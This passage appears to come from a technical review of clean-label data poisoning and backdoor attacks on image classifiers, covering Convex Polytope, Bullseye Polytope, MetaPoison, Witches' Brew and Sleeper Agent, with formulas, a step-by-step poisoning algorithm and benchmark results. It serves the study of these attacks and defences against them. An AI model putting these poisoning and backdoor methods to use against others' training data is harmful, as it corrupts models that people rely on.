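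Now suppose the attacker places the poisons at (0, 6), (−6, −3) and (6, −3). Each is more than 5 units from the target, but they form a triangle around it whose nearest side is 3 units away. With the trainer's extractor, that side and the target can each move at most one unit towards the other, so they stay at least one unit apart. The other two sides start further away, so the target stays inside the triangle. If all three corners are on one side of a straight boundary, the whole triangle is on that side, including the target. So if the trained last layer gives the poisons their label, it also gives the target that label.

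### Convex Polytope

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. The region enclosed by a set of points is called their convex polytope, and it consists of every weighted average of the points with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues proved that if the target's features lie in the convex polytope of the poisons' features, then every linear classifier that gives all the poisons a certain label also gives it to the target.

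The proof is short. For a feature vector $z$, the score of the poisons' class minus the score of any other class has the form $w^\top z+b$. This is positive for every poison $z_j$ if the classifier gives the poisons their label. For a weighted average with weights $c_j$,

$$w^\top\Big(\sum_j c_j z_j\Big)+b=\sum_j c_j\,(w^\top z_j+b)>0$$

The poisons' class therefore also has the highest score at the target. Conversely, if the target is outside the polytope, some linear classifier separates it from all the poisons.

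The attacker, who has $m$ surrogates and $k$ poisons, minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,f_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}$$

Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th surrogate's feature extractor, $t$ is the target and $p_j$ is the $j$-th poison. The numerator is the squared distance from the target to a weighted average of the poisons, and the denominator keeps surrogates with large feature values from dominating the sum. Each surrogate has its own weights $c_{ij}$, so the target can be at any point in the polytope, and that point can differ between surrogates. In each round the attacker finds the best weights for the current poisons, takes one gradient step on the poisons' pixels, and clips any change larger than ε to ε.

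While computing the poisons, Zhu and colleagues also used dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's neurons. Each surrogate then behaves like a slightly different network in every round, so the attacker gets more variety without storing more networks.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than in the example. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, while the feature spaces of real extractors have hundreds or thousands, so on an extractor the attacker has not seen, the target will almost never be exactly inside the polytope and can only be close to it. Convex Polytope's condition is still easier to meet than feature collision's, because the target can be close to any point in the polytope instead of having to be close to one of the poisons.

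In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues pretrained the networks on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and then trained a new last layer on 500 others, 50 per class. Five of the 500 were poisons made from pictures of ships, meant to get one particular frog classified as a ship. The attacker targeted 50 frogs, one at a time, and had 18 surrogate networks with six architectures. The trainer's networks included those six architectures, trained from different random weights, and two that were not among the surrogates.

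Feature collision using all the surrogates succeeded on at most half the targets for every network, while Convex Polytope succeeded on about half or more for most networks. However, the perturbation bound was 25.5/255, so these poisons could be far noisier than an 8/255 bound would allow.

When the trainer also fine-tuned the feature extractor, Convex Polytope as described almost never succeeded. Zhu and colleagues then surrounded the target in the features of several layers instead of only the last. The success rate rose above 60% on every network whose architecture was among the surrogates, but the attack still transferred very poorly to GoogLeNet, whose architecture differs more from those of the surrogates.

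### Bullseye Polytope

According to *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020), Convex Polytope stops improving the poisons too early. If the triangle in the example is moved up by three units, the poisons are at (0, 9), (−6, 0) and (6, 0), and the target at (0, 0) is on the bottom side, halfway between two of them. With weights of 0, ½ and ½, the weighted average of the poisons is at the target, so the distance is zero and the attacker has no reason to continue. But if the trainer's extractor moves the target down by one unit and leaves the poisons where they are, the target is outside the triangle.

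Bullseye Polytope fixes every weight at $1/k$, which is ⅓ in the example. The average of the three poisons is then (0, 3), three units from the target, and the attacker keeps adjusting the poisons until their average reaches the target. Moving the whole triangle down three units does this and restores the original triangle, with the target at its centre.

Aghakhani and colleagues corrected Zhu and colleagues' description of feature collision as the special case of Convex Polytope with equal weights. Equal weights require only the poisons' average to match the target, while feature collision pulls each poison towards the target separately. In the centred triangle, the average is exactly on the target, but the poisons' squared distances from it are 36, 45 and 45, so feature collision would keep pulling them inwards.

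Fixing the weights also saves time. Convex Polytope took about 17 hours on a graphics processor to compute five poisons with 18 surrogates, about 15 of which were spent finding the weights. Bullseye Polytope took 47 minutes for the same number of rounds.

Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the frog and ship experiments with both attacks. Their best results came from variants that averaged each poison's features over several random dropout selections. With three selections, Bullseye Polytope's success rate was 7.44 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's when the trainer retrained only the last layer, and 26.75 points higher when all layers changed. Neither attack worked against GoogLeNet when all layers changed. In that test both attacks stopped after 1,500 rounds, whereas Zhu and colleagues had allowed up to 4,000. The lower limit may have favoured the attack that improves faster.

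To test whether centring was the cause, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. Sets with more nearly equal weights generally had higher success rates, especially on architectures that were not among the surrogates. If only fixing the weights mattered, all nine sets should have had similar success rates.

Some of the attack's failures come from the trainer's other images. When the training set contained genuine frog images with features very close to the target's, the last layer often still classified the target as a frog, and sometimes classified a few of the poisons as frogs too. In a shorter test of 800 rounds with five poisons, the trained networks assigned only about 84% of the poisons the labels they were given in the training set, so the condition for Zhu and colleagues' guarantee was often not met. Using ten poisons raised Bullseye Polytope's success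 rate from 42.5% to 57.75%, probably because the poisons then outnumbered the nearby frogs more often.

With five poisons and 800 rounds, the success rate rose from 4.5% at a perturbation bound of 0.01 of the full range to 33% at 0.03 (close to 8/255) and 42.5% at 0.1. Raising the bound further made almost no difference. The choice of classes had a modest effect on average. The success rate was 40.83% over all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 47.25% for frogs and ships. Aeroplanes and deer, however, made much less effective poisons.

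All these experiments target one fixed image, but two photographs of the same object are rarely identical. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore replaced the target's features with the average features of several photographs of one object, using cars photographed from all sides. With five photographs per car and only five poisons, the attack succeeded on 49.56% of photographs from new angles when the trainer retrained only the last layer, over 16 percentage points more than with a single photograph. An attacker who has photographs of an object in advance could therefore cause a classifier to mislabel new photographs of it.

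The attacker's knowledge of the extractor's training data made a larger difference. In the main transfer tests, the attacker trained the surrogates on the same 48,000 images that the trainer had used for pretraining. Zhu and colleagues also trained surrogates on entirely different CIFAR-10 images and concluded that Convex Polytope may remain powerful without access to the trainer's data. When Aghakhani and colleagues ran a similar test, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time, even though the surrogates' images still came from the same collection as the trainer's. Centring the target brought almost no improvement.

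Researchers still use these attacks to test defences. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), for example, included both feature collision and Bullseye Polytope. However, success rates on unfamiliar extractors were much lower in re-tests under common conditions, with one surrogate and a bound of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, all three attacks almost always fail against a network trained from scratch.

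## MetaPoison and Witches' Brew: networks trained from scratch

When a trainer starts from random weights, the attacker has no feature extractor to copy. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) therefore returned to the two-level problem and estimated how each pixel of each poison would affect the target after training. Muñoz-González and colleagues had tried this on a deep network three years earlier by differentiating back through many training steps, but they had barely raised its error.

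### MetaPoison: two steps ahead, from many starting points

The attacker takes a partly trained network and simulates only two steps of the trainer's gradient descent:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(X_p,\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(X_p,\theta_1)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the network's current weights, $X_p$ is the poisons' pixels, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the clean images and the poisons together. The attacker then computes the loss on the target under the false label, with the weights $\theta_2$. As in back-gradient optimisation, the chain rule gives the effect of every poison pixel on that loss. The attacker changes the pixels slightly to lower the loss, clips any change that exceeds the perturbation bound, and starts again.

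Training took about 80,000 steps in these experiments, so two steps are a tiny part of it. Huang and colleagues examined this gap with frogs as poisons and an aeroplane as the target. Their loss is negative only when the network gives the target the false label. After 25 rounds of adjusting the poisons, the loss two steps ahead had fallen from about 9 to about 4, not enough to change the classification, and it then stopped falling. But the trainer's network trains on the poisons again in every epoch, and their small effects add up. On fully trained networks, the poisons kept getting more effective for up to 200 rounds.

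Simulating one training step produced worse poisons than simulating two, but anything from two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve did only slightly better. Huang and colleagues argue for stopping early because most of the useful gradient comes from the first few steps, while numerical errors grow with each one. They add that following one training run exactly would fit the poisons to that run's random initial weights and batch order, which the trainer's run will not share.

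The main obstacle was overfitting, since poisons computed on a single network had little effect on a new one. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 networks at different stages of training, from untrained to 23 epochs. In each round, the attacker simulates two training steps from every network, averages the 24 resulting losses on the target, and updates the poisons once. Each network then trains for another epoch on clean data. When a network reaches the end of the range, the attacker resets it to new random weights. In a test without these resets, success fell from 60% to 51%.

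### What MetaPoison achieved

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8/255 and a recolouring that replaced each colour in an image with a nearby one. For each pair of classes, Huang and colleagues computed poisons for ten targets, one at a time, and trained six new networks on each poisoned dataset. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target the chosen false label.

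With a poison budget of 1%, or 500 images, MetaPoison succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the classes. On ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, poisoned dog images made the network classify 72% of the target birds as dogs. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test. Most of MetaPoison's effect disappeared when the budget was cut from 1% to 0.1%, although even a single poisoned dog image occasionally worked against ResNet20.

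By default, the networks trained without data augmentation or weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), and ResNet20 reached a validation accuracy of only about 80%. Huang and colleagues tested augmentation and other settings separately, and these reduced the attack's success somewhat. Poisons computed on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, but those computed on one of the two, VGG13, worked much less well on ResNet20.

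MetaPoison also outperformed Poison Frogs when the trainer fine-tuned every layer of a pretrained network. It reached 100% success with about 25 poisons and no overlay of the target, while Poison Frogs needed an overlay and about 50 poisons to reach 60%. Before fine-tuning, MetaPoison's poisons did not lie near the target in feature space, or even within the target's class. A defender who looks for poisons whose features fall in the wrong class could therefore miss them.

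In one variant, which resembles cloaking, the attacker perturbs images from the target's own class so that the trained network no longer recognises the target. Any wrong label counts as success. This worked on 100% of trained networks with a bird as the target and 95% with an aeroplane. However, the budget was 10% of the training set, which on CIFAR-10 equals a whole class, and the attacker knew the exact target picture. People who cloak their photos need a broader kind of failure, but when Huang and colleagues tried to make a network fail on birds in general, its error rose by only a few percentage points.

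Another result is more encouraging for people who publish altered photos, since they usually cannot know which images a crawler will take. Huang and colleagues computed 5,000 poisons together and gave the trainer 500 of them. These worked better than 500 poisons computed as a set of only 500, so the attack evidently doesn't depend on the trainer collecting every poison.

### The cost of simulating training

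Computing 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on one graphics processor, according to Huang and colleagues. Geiping and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on MetaPoison, converted the cost into epochs of ordinary training. Each of the 24 networks takes two simulated steps and one clean step per round. They doubled this for the differentiation and multiplied by 60 rounds, which gives 3 × 2 × 24 × 60 = 8,640 epochs. With the initial training of the 24 networks, their total is 8,893. (They give that initial training as 253 epochs, but the numbers from 0 to 23 add up to 276, so the total should be 8,916.)

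By comparison, Geiping and colleagues trained each attacked network for 40 epochs. Computing the poisons therefore takes over 200 times as much computation as training the network. This is practical for CIFAR-10's tiny images, but Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet.

### Witches' Brew: matching the gradient of a mislabelled target

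Witches' Brew perturbs correctly labelled images to imitate the simplest attack, which is adding the target to the training set with the false label. That example would affect training only through its gradient, so if the combined gradient of the perturbed images resembles that gradient, training on them should have a similar effect. The method does not simulate any training steps.

In symbols, the two gradients are

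$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\mathrm{adv}}\big),\qquad g_p(\Delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)$$

The first belongs to the target $x^t$ under the false label $y^{\mathrm{adv}}$, and the second is the sum over the $P$ poisons under their correct labels. The attacker keeps the weights $\theta$ of an already trained network fixed and looks for the perturbations $\Delta$ that minimise

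$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\;g_p(\Delta)\rangle}{\|g_t\|\;\|g_p(\Delta)\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite.

Suppose a network has only two weights, so that every gradient is a pair of numbers. The gradient for the target under the false label "dog" is (3, 4). Two ordinary photographs of dogs have gradients (3, −1) and (1, −2), which add up to (4, −3). The inner product of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and $\mathcal{B}$ is 1. The attacker then perturbs the photographs until their gradients are (3, 1) and (1, 2), which add up to (4, 3). Since (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, the cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and $\mathcal{B}$ is 0.04.

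The trainer now takes a step with a learning rate of 0.01 on these two photographs and some clean images whose gradients add up to (−2, −1). If the photographs are unaltered, the total gradient is (2, −4). Its inner product with (3, 4) is −10, so the step raises the loss on the false label by about 0.1, and the network becomes less likely to call the target a dog. If the photographs are poisoned, the total gradient is (2, 2) and the inner product is 14, so the step lowers that loss by about 0.14, even though every image in the batch is correctly labeled.

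The cosine ignores the length of the gradients. Geiping and colleagues chose it because gradients vary enormously in length over the course of training, so the attacker could not match their size at every stage. In their tests, matching length as well as direction reduced success from 91.25% to 61.25%, and worked better only for unusually narrow networks. Length still affects the result. If the poisons' gradient in the example were ten times shorter, at (0.4, 0.3), $\mathcal{B}$ would still be 0.04, but the clean images would outweigh the poisons and the loss on the false label would rise.

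### The algorithm

An attack on one target takes the following steps:

1. Train a network on clean data or download one, and keep its weights fixed.
2. Choose the images to poison from the class that the target should appear to belong to.
3. Give each image a random perturbation within the bound.
4. Randomly shift, crop and flip the perturbed images, then compute $\mathcal{B}$.
5. Change the perturbations slightly in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{B}$, and clip them to the bound.
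6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until they have run 250 times.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 from new random perturbations, eight times in all, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

The computation needs only one network, whose weights never change. It also processes only the poisons and the target, so the attacker doesn't need the rest of the training set. As a result, Witches' Brew could poison ImageNet in less than four hours on one graphics processor, using a network that anyone can download.

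The random changes in step 4 imitate the data augmentation that the trainer will probably use. Without them, the attacker may compute a pattern that works only when every pixel stays in place. Geiping and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10. It succeeded every time when neither the attacker nor the trainer used augmentation, 32.5% of the time when only the trainer used it, and 91.25% of the time when both did. They concluded that this step could replace an ensemble of eight networks without extra computation.

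### When the small pushes add up

Geiping and colleagues also gave conditions under which ordinary training provably lowers the attacker's loss, which is the loss on the target under the false label. Suppose the trainer uses gradient descent, and the gradient of the attacker's loss changes smoothly as the weights change. If the training gradient is within 90 degrees of that gradient, a small enough step lowers the attacker's loss. If the cosine between the two gradients also stays above some fixed positive number from a certain point in training onwards, the gradient of the attacker's loss eventually shrinks to zero.

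How small the step must be depends partly on the lengths of the two gradients. The longer the training gradient is compared with the target's, the smaller the step has to be. (The proposition as printed has this ratio upside down, but the proof in the appendix has it the right way round.)

The proposition assumes that the gradients stay aligned, which Geiping and colleagues call its strongest assumption. This is hard to satisfy because the attacker aligns them for one set of weights, while the trainer's network starts from different weights and passes through thousands more. The proposition also concerns the gradient of the whole training loss, but the algorithm aligns only the gradient of the poisons, which may make up 1% of the data. Even when both conditions hold, the result guarantees only that training approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer help the attacker,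 and the network may still classify the target correctly there.

The proposition therefore explains how the attack can work but does not guarantee that it will. Geiping and colleagues provide better evidence from measurements they made during training. Early on, the average cosine between the target's gradient and each batch's gradient was positive with or without poisons. Later it became negative in the clean network, so ordinary training was pushing the target away from the false label, but it stayed positive in the poisoned network. Training methods that add noise to the gradients can disturb this alignment, but they also make the network much less accurate.

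### Ten targets and eight networks each

The outcome of a poisoning attack varies with the target, the classes and the randomness of training, so Geiping and colleagues drew ten random cases, each with a target, a false label and a set of images to poison. They computed one poisoned dataset per case and trained eight new networks on each. Each percentage in the table below is based on 80 trained networks but only ten targets.

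Witches' Brew compared objectives by replacing its cosine objective with that of Poison Frogs or Bullseye Polytope and keeping the rest of its procedure the same. For the comparison with MetaPoison, it used MetaPoison's original code. The poison budget was 1%, and the trainer used augmentation and weight decay.

| Attack | ResNet-18, bound 16/255 | Six-layer network, bound 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew | 90% | 86.25% |
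| MetaPoison | 42.5% | 35% (at 16/255) |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3.75% | 78.75% |
| Poison Frogs | 1.25% | 52.5% |

On ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, Poison Frogs succeeded once in 80 attempts and Witches' Brew 72 times. But on the shallow network, both feature-space attacks succeeded more than half the time. So feature collision can work against a network trained from scratch if the network is simple and the bound is large.

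The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MetaPoison, whose settings had been tuned for a bound of 8/255 with a colour change. On the six-layer network, MetaPoison did worse at 32/255 than at 16/255, so Geiping and colleagues reported the better result. The gap on ResNet-18 is probably too wide for tuning alone to explain. The 90% success rate of Witches' Brew also depends on the bound. In a common benchmark with a bound of 8/255, it succeeded 45% of the time on the same architecture.

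An attacker who wants several images misclassified has to divide the budget among them. At a budget of 1%, success fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36.25% for four. With 16 targets and a budget of 4%, the network misclassified each target only 18% of the time. The targets were unrelated images, and several photographs of one person might well be easier to attack together. Even so, the result is consistent with MetaPoison's difficulty with whole classes.

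### ImageNet and Google's AutoML

The largest experiments used ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes. At a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 8/255, Witches' Brew succeeded in eight of ten cases (80%) against ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues trained only one network per case because training on ImageNet takes a lot of computation.

All the poisons come from the class whose label the attacker wants, so a small budget can cover much of that class. Huang and colleagues point out that one class in a balanced dataset of 1,000 classes makes up only 0.1% of the images. A budget of 0.05% therefore means altering about half the images in that class. In the otter example, the budget was 0.1%, and the attacker altered practically every photograph of a Labrador in the training set. An outsider who posts pictures and waits for a crawler would rarely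 control so much of one class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a budget of 1% is a tenth of one class.

The attack can work even if the trainer doesn't keep every image. Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of the ImageNet training data, clean images and poisons alike, and the attack succeeded in all five runs. With 70% removed, it succeeded in three of five. These are small samples, but the results are consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that a random subset of poisons still works.

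Both papers also tested their attacks on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on uploaded images without revealing the architecture or training settings. For MetaPoison, Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisons computed on ResNet20. Across 20 trained models, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time with 0.5% of the training images poisoned.

Geiping and colleagues uploaded a version of ImageNet with altered Labrador images and had the service train five models. The false label was the top prediction for the otter in only one model, but it was among the top five predictions in all of them, so the attack clearly influenced a system that the attacker knew almost nothing about. The test used only one target and a bound of 32/255, four times the bound in the main ImageNet result.

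### Sleeper Agent: the backdoor version

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapted gradient matching to backdoors. The attacker wants the network to misclassify any image of a certain class that carries a small colourful patch. The attacker averages the gradient over many images with the patch and the false label, then perturbs training images of the false class so that their gradient matches this average. The patch never appears in the training data, so a person inspecting the data cannot find it there.

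Plain gradient matching, with the patch placed at random, succeeded on only 34% of patched images from CIFAR-10. Souri and colleagues raised this to 85% with two changes. The original method ignores the length of the gradients, so they chose to poison the images with the longest ones, which have more influence on training. It also uses a network trained only on clean data, so they retrained the attacker's network on the partly finished poisons four times during the computation to bring its weights closer to those of a poisoned network.

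These results used a 1% budget and a perturbation bound of 16/255. At 8/255, the success rate fell to 37%. Poisons computed on a single ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time on other architectures. An attack on ImageNet with a budget of 0.05% succeeded 44% of the time.

### Later tests of gradient matching

Xu and colleagues ran the most extensive recent test on CIFAR-10, using gradient matching against ResNet-18 at a budget of 1%. They targeted 100 pictures of aeroplanes, tried all nine false labels for each, and trained eight networks per attack. The average success rate was 79%, not far below the original 90%, but results varied widely between attacks. Of the 900 attacks, 59% succeeded on all eight networks, while 17% succeeded on fewer than 40% of them.

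As with feature collision, targets that clean networks classify correctly throughout training were harder to poison. For aeroplanes, the success rate was 94% on the 50 least consistently classified targets and 47% on the 50 most consistent ones. Some of the easy targets needed little or no poisoning, since across all ten classes a clean network already gave the attacker's chosen label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and label. Xu and colleagues excluded these combinations from a later analysis, but apparently not from this comparison.

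The gap was wider at smaller budgets. With dogs as targets, attacks with a budget of 1% succeeded almost every time on both groups, but at 0.1% they succeeded on 66% of the least consistently classified dogs and 26% of the most consistently classified. On VGG-13, another convolutional network, gradient matching succeeded every time on the least consistently classified targets and 9% or 22% of the time on the most consistently classified, depending on the false label. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, where success varied between 25% and 94%. Xu and colleagues suspect that their networks had not learned that dataset well enough for the measure to be reliable.

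These networks use designs that are about a decade old, and the attacker knew both the architecture and the training procedure. In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tried gradient matching on vision transformers, a newer design, with modern training recipes and much stronger augmentation. They wanted to help dataset owners find out whether somebody had trained a model on their data. The owner perturbs 0.1% of the images, within a bound of 16/255, so that a model trained on the dataset gives secret labels to ten images of random noise.

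The method detected such models on ImageNet, and it still worked, though with less confidence, when the owner and the trainer used different architectures or augmentation. But detecting a model is much easier than making it misclassify one photograph, because the owner only needs the secret label to be among the model's ten most likely labels for a few of the noise images. With 1,000 classes, a model that wasn't trained on the data has a 1% chance of this for each image, and only about a 1 in 9,000 chance for three or more of the ten images. A noise image, unlike a photograph of an otter, also has no true class for the network to learn. *Data Taggants* is good evidence that matched gradients can influence modern networks, but it doesn't establish that Witches' Brew would reach its old success rates on them.

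Researchers still use gradient matching to test defences. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports detecting Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, and in 2026 Han and colleagues included gradient matching among the attacks they used to test SAGE's filtering.

Differentiating through training, which Witches' Brew avoided because of the computation required, has since become more practical. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes an attack that optimises the poisons this way to lower a network's overall accuracy, which Muñoz-González and colleagues had failed to do on a deep network. Altering 2.5% of the training data reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14%, while the best earlier method reduced it by less than 1%. The changes to the chosen images were not limited to small perturbations, so a person might notice the poisons. The network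 was also trained for only 12 epochs, and the method requires modifying the training algorithm so that gradients through it behave smoothly.

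## A common benchmark: how results depend on the test conditions

The reported success rates for these attacks come from tests with different networks, datasets, perturbation bounds and training procedures, so comparing them reveals little about which attack is stronger. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore rebuilt four attacks in one framework. They recreated each attack's original test as closely as they could, then changed one condition at a time. The attacks were feature collision, Convex Polytope and two backdoors. The clean-label backdoor adds a small patch to perturbed training images. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses poisons that resemble patched images in feature space but contain no patch.

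Most results come from 100 trials, each with a randomly drawn network, target, base class and set of base images. The original papers used 30 trials per experiment for feature collision and 50 for Convex Polytope, mostly with the same pairs of classes and always with the same pretrained networks.

### Changing one condition at a time

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
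| Original test, recreated | 92% | 88% |
| Network trained with augmentation, normalisation and a different optimiser | 51% | 19% (12% in the appendix) |
| ResNet-18 as the trainer's network | 4% | 88% (unchanged) |
| Perturbation bound of 8/255 | 7% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 pretrained on a separate dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Architecture the attacker has not seen | 4% | 16% |
| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% |
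| Classes from the original paper instead of random ones | 80% | 83% |

The second row combines several changes to the original tests, which used networks trained without augmentation and with Adam, an optimiser that sets the step size separately for each weight. Schwarzschild and colleagues added augmentation and normalisation (rescaling the colour values), and replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser for image networks. When they kept Adam but made the other two changes, feature collision succeeded 42% of the time and Convex Polytope 37%. The optimiser seems to matter for Convex Polytope, but the gap between 42% and 51% for feature collision could easily be due to chance. Most people training a network would use augmentation anyway, since it raised ResNet-18's test accuracy from 87% to 95%.

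Feature collision succeeded in the original experiment mostly because the network was a small AlexNet. It almost always failed against ResNet-18, apparently even when the attacker computed the poisons on a ResNet-18. It also depended on large changes to the images. The recreated test included the 30% overlay of the target, which a bound of 8/255 largely rules out. Convex Polytope's success rate fell by only eight percentage points under the same bound, although its original poisons were extremely noisy. Most of that noise was evidently unnecessary, at least when the attacker had the trainer's feature extractor.

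In the original tests, the trainer fine-tuned the network on images it had already seen in pretraining, whereas people normally fine-tune on new data. This also meant that the attacker altered the training data only for the last few epochs. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore pretrained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Every attack except Convex Polytope did worse than in its original test, so they concluded that proper transfer learning may be less vulnerable.

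But for feature collision, this test changed the architecture as well as the pretraining data. Its 16% is higher than the 4% it achieved against the earlier ResNet-18 networks. The hidden-trigger backdoor also did slightly better than in the earlier ResNet-18 test (25% compared with 18%), and Convex Polytope rose from 88% to 100%. So separate pretraining data may make these attacks easier, possibly because an extractor trained on other classes separates the new ones less cleanly.

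Mirroring the target was a simple substitute for photographing the same object again. An attacker who wants a system to overlook their car cannot know exactly how the car will look to the camera, and feature collision failed 93% of the time even when the expected picture was only mirrored. Bullseye Polytope has a variant for this problem that uses several photographs of each object.

Both attacks did slightly better on random pairs of classes than on the original pairs, although the paper's main text describes success rates as changing dramatically when the classes are random. The original choice of classes therefore doesn't seem to have exaggerated the attacks' reported success.

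The backdoors were just as sensitive to the test conditions. The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 1% with augmentation and normalisation, and to 10% with a perturbation bound of 8/255. Replacing its patch with the hidden-trigger attack's patch, at the same size, reduced the rate to 2%. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate was 69% with an 8-by-8-pixel patch but only 20% with a 3-by-3-pixel patch.

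### The benchmark and its results

Schwarzschild and colleagues then proposed a benchmark that tests every attack on the same 100 random choices of target and base images, with a perturbation bound of 8/255. Backdoor attacks may use any patch of 5 by 5 pixels. All networks are trained with data augmentation and normalisation.

In the CIFAR-10 transfer test, the trainer freezes an extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker receives one ResNet-18, which the trainer also uses in the white-box test. In the black-box test, the trainer uses two architectures the attacker has not seen, VGG11 and MobileNetV2, and the result is the average of the two. For training from scratch, the attacker may poison 500 of the 50,000 images, and the result is the average over all three architectures.

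A second set of tests uses TinyImageNet. The attacker may poison 250 images in each test, and the test that trains a model from scratch has only 25 trials because it takes so much computation.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: white-box / black-box | CIFAR-10: from scratch | TinyImageNet: white-box / black-box | TinyImageNet: from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% / 7% | 1.3% | 49% / 2% | 4% |
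| Convex Polytope | 33% / 7% | 0.7% | 14% / 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% / 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% / 10.5% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | 26% | not tested | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% / 6.5% | 1% | 3% / 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% / 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% / 0.5% | 0% |

Bullseye Polytope is by far the strongest attack when the attacker has the trainer's feature extractor, but on CIFAR-10 its success rate falls by nine tenths when the attacker does not. All five attacks tested are about equally weak against unfamiliar extractors. The paper's appendix gives different figures for several attacks, including 16% and 3.5% for feature collision, but the same figures for Bullseye Polytope.

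Some of the black-box successes may be ordinary classification errors that the poison did not cause. Networks fine-tuned in this way on 2,500 clean images misclassified 20% to 25% of test images. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, between 2% and 3% of random targets would receive the attacker's label without any attack. Unless the benchmark excluded such targets, a black-box success rate of 3.5% or even 7% is weak evidence that an attack transfers.

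When classifiers are trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, only Witches' Brew is clearly effective. Bullseye Polytope did better than Witches' Brew on TinyImageNet, but each figure is based on 25 trials and has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the benchmark doesn't establish which attack is stronger there. The trainer in that test also used the same architecture as the attacker.

Geiping and colleagues ran Witches' Brew on the same CIFAR-10 benchmark and reported averages of 30%, 33% and 41%, depending on which networks they used to compute the poisons.

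| Source and surrogate networks | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 45% | 25% | 8% | 26% |
| Geiping and colleagues, one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 30% |
| Geiping and colleagues, four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33% |
| Geiping and colleagues, two networks of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% | 41% |

With one surrogate, the two papers' results agree on ResNet-18 and VGG11, and the difference in their averages comes entirely from MobileNetV2. Neither paper explains this difference. A gap of 11 percentage points between two sets of 100 trials could be due to chance, or to different training settings, since Geiping and colleagues usually trained for 40 epochs and the benchmark specifies 200.

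The average reached 41% because the attacker computed those poisons on all three architectures that the trainers would use. Most of the gain came from VGG11, where success rose from 8% to 35%. Using four ResNet-18s instead of one had not helped there. Computing poisons on several architectures is useful to an attacker who can guess which few a trainer might choose, but the 41% average doesn't measure transfer to an unfamiliar architecture. The 8% on VGG11 and the 25–36% on MobileNetV2 are better estimates of that.

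### Poison budget: a number or a share?

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether a percentage is enough to describe the poison budget by keeping it at 1% and enlarging the dataset. In their recreation of the original settings, Convex Polytope succeeded every time with 5 poisons among 500 images, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. The clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92% over the same range. Which attack does better at 1% therefore depends on the size of the dataset.

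Convex Polytope's decline fits the caveat in *Poison Frogs* that a last layer with few training examples can learn any labels it is given. The backdoor test trained networks from scratch, and a network trained that way on 500 images learns little.

The number of poisons alone can be even more misleading. The benchmark paper reports two experiments on feature collision that together separate the effect of the number of poisons from the effect of their share of the training set. In one, the training set stayed at 2,500 images while the number of poisons rose. In the other, the training set grew with the number of poisons, so that they always made up 1% of it.

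| Number of poisons | Success with 2,500 training images | Success when poisons are 1% of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 22% |
| 50 | 23% | 10% |
| 100 | 59% | 23% |
| 250 | 93% | 14% |

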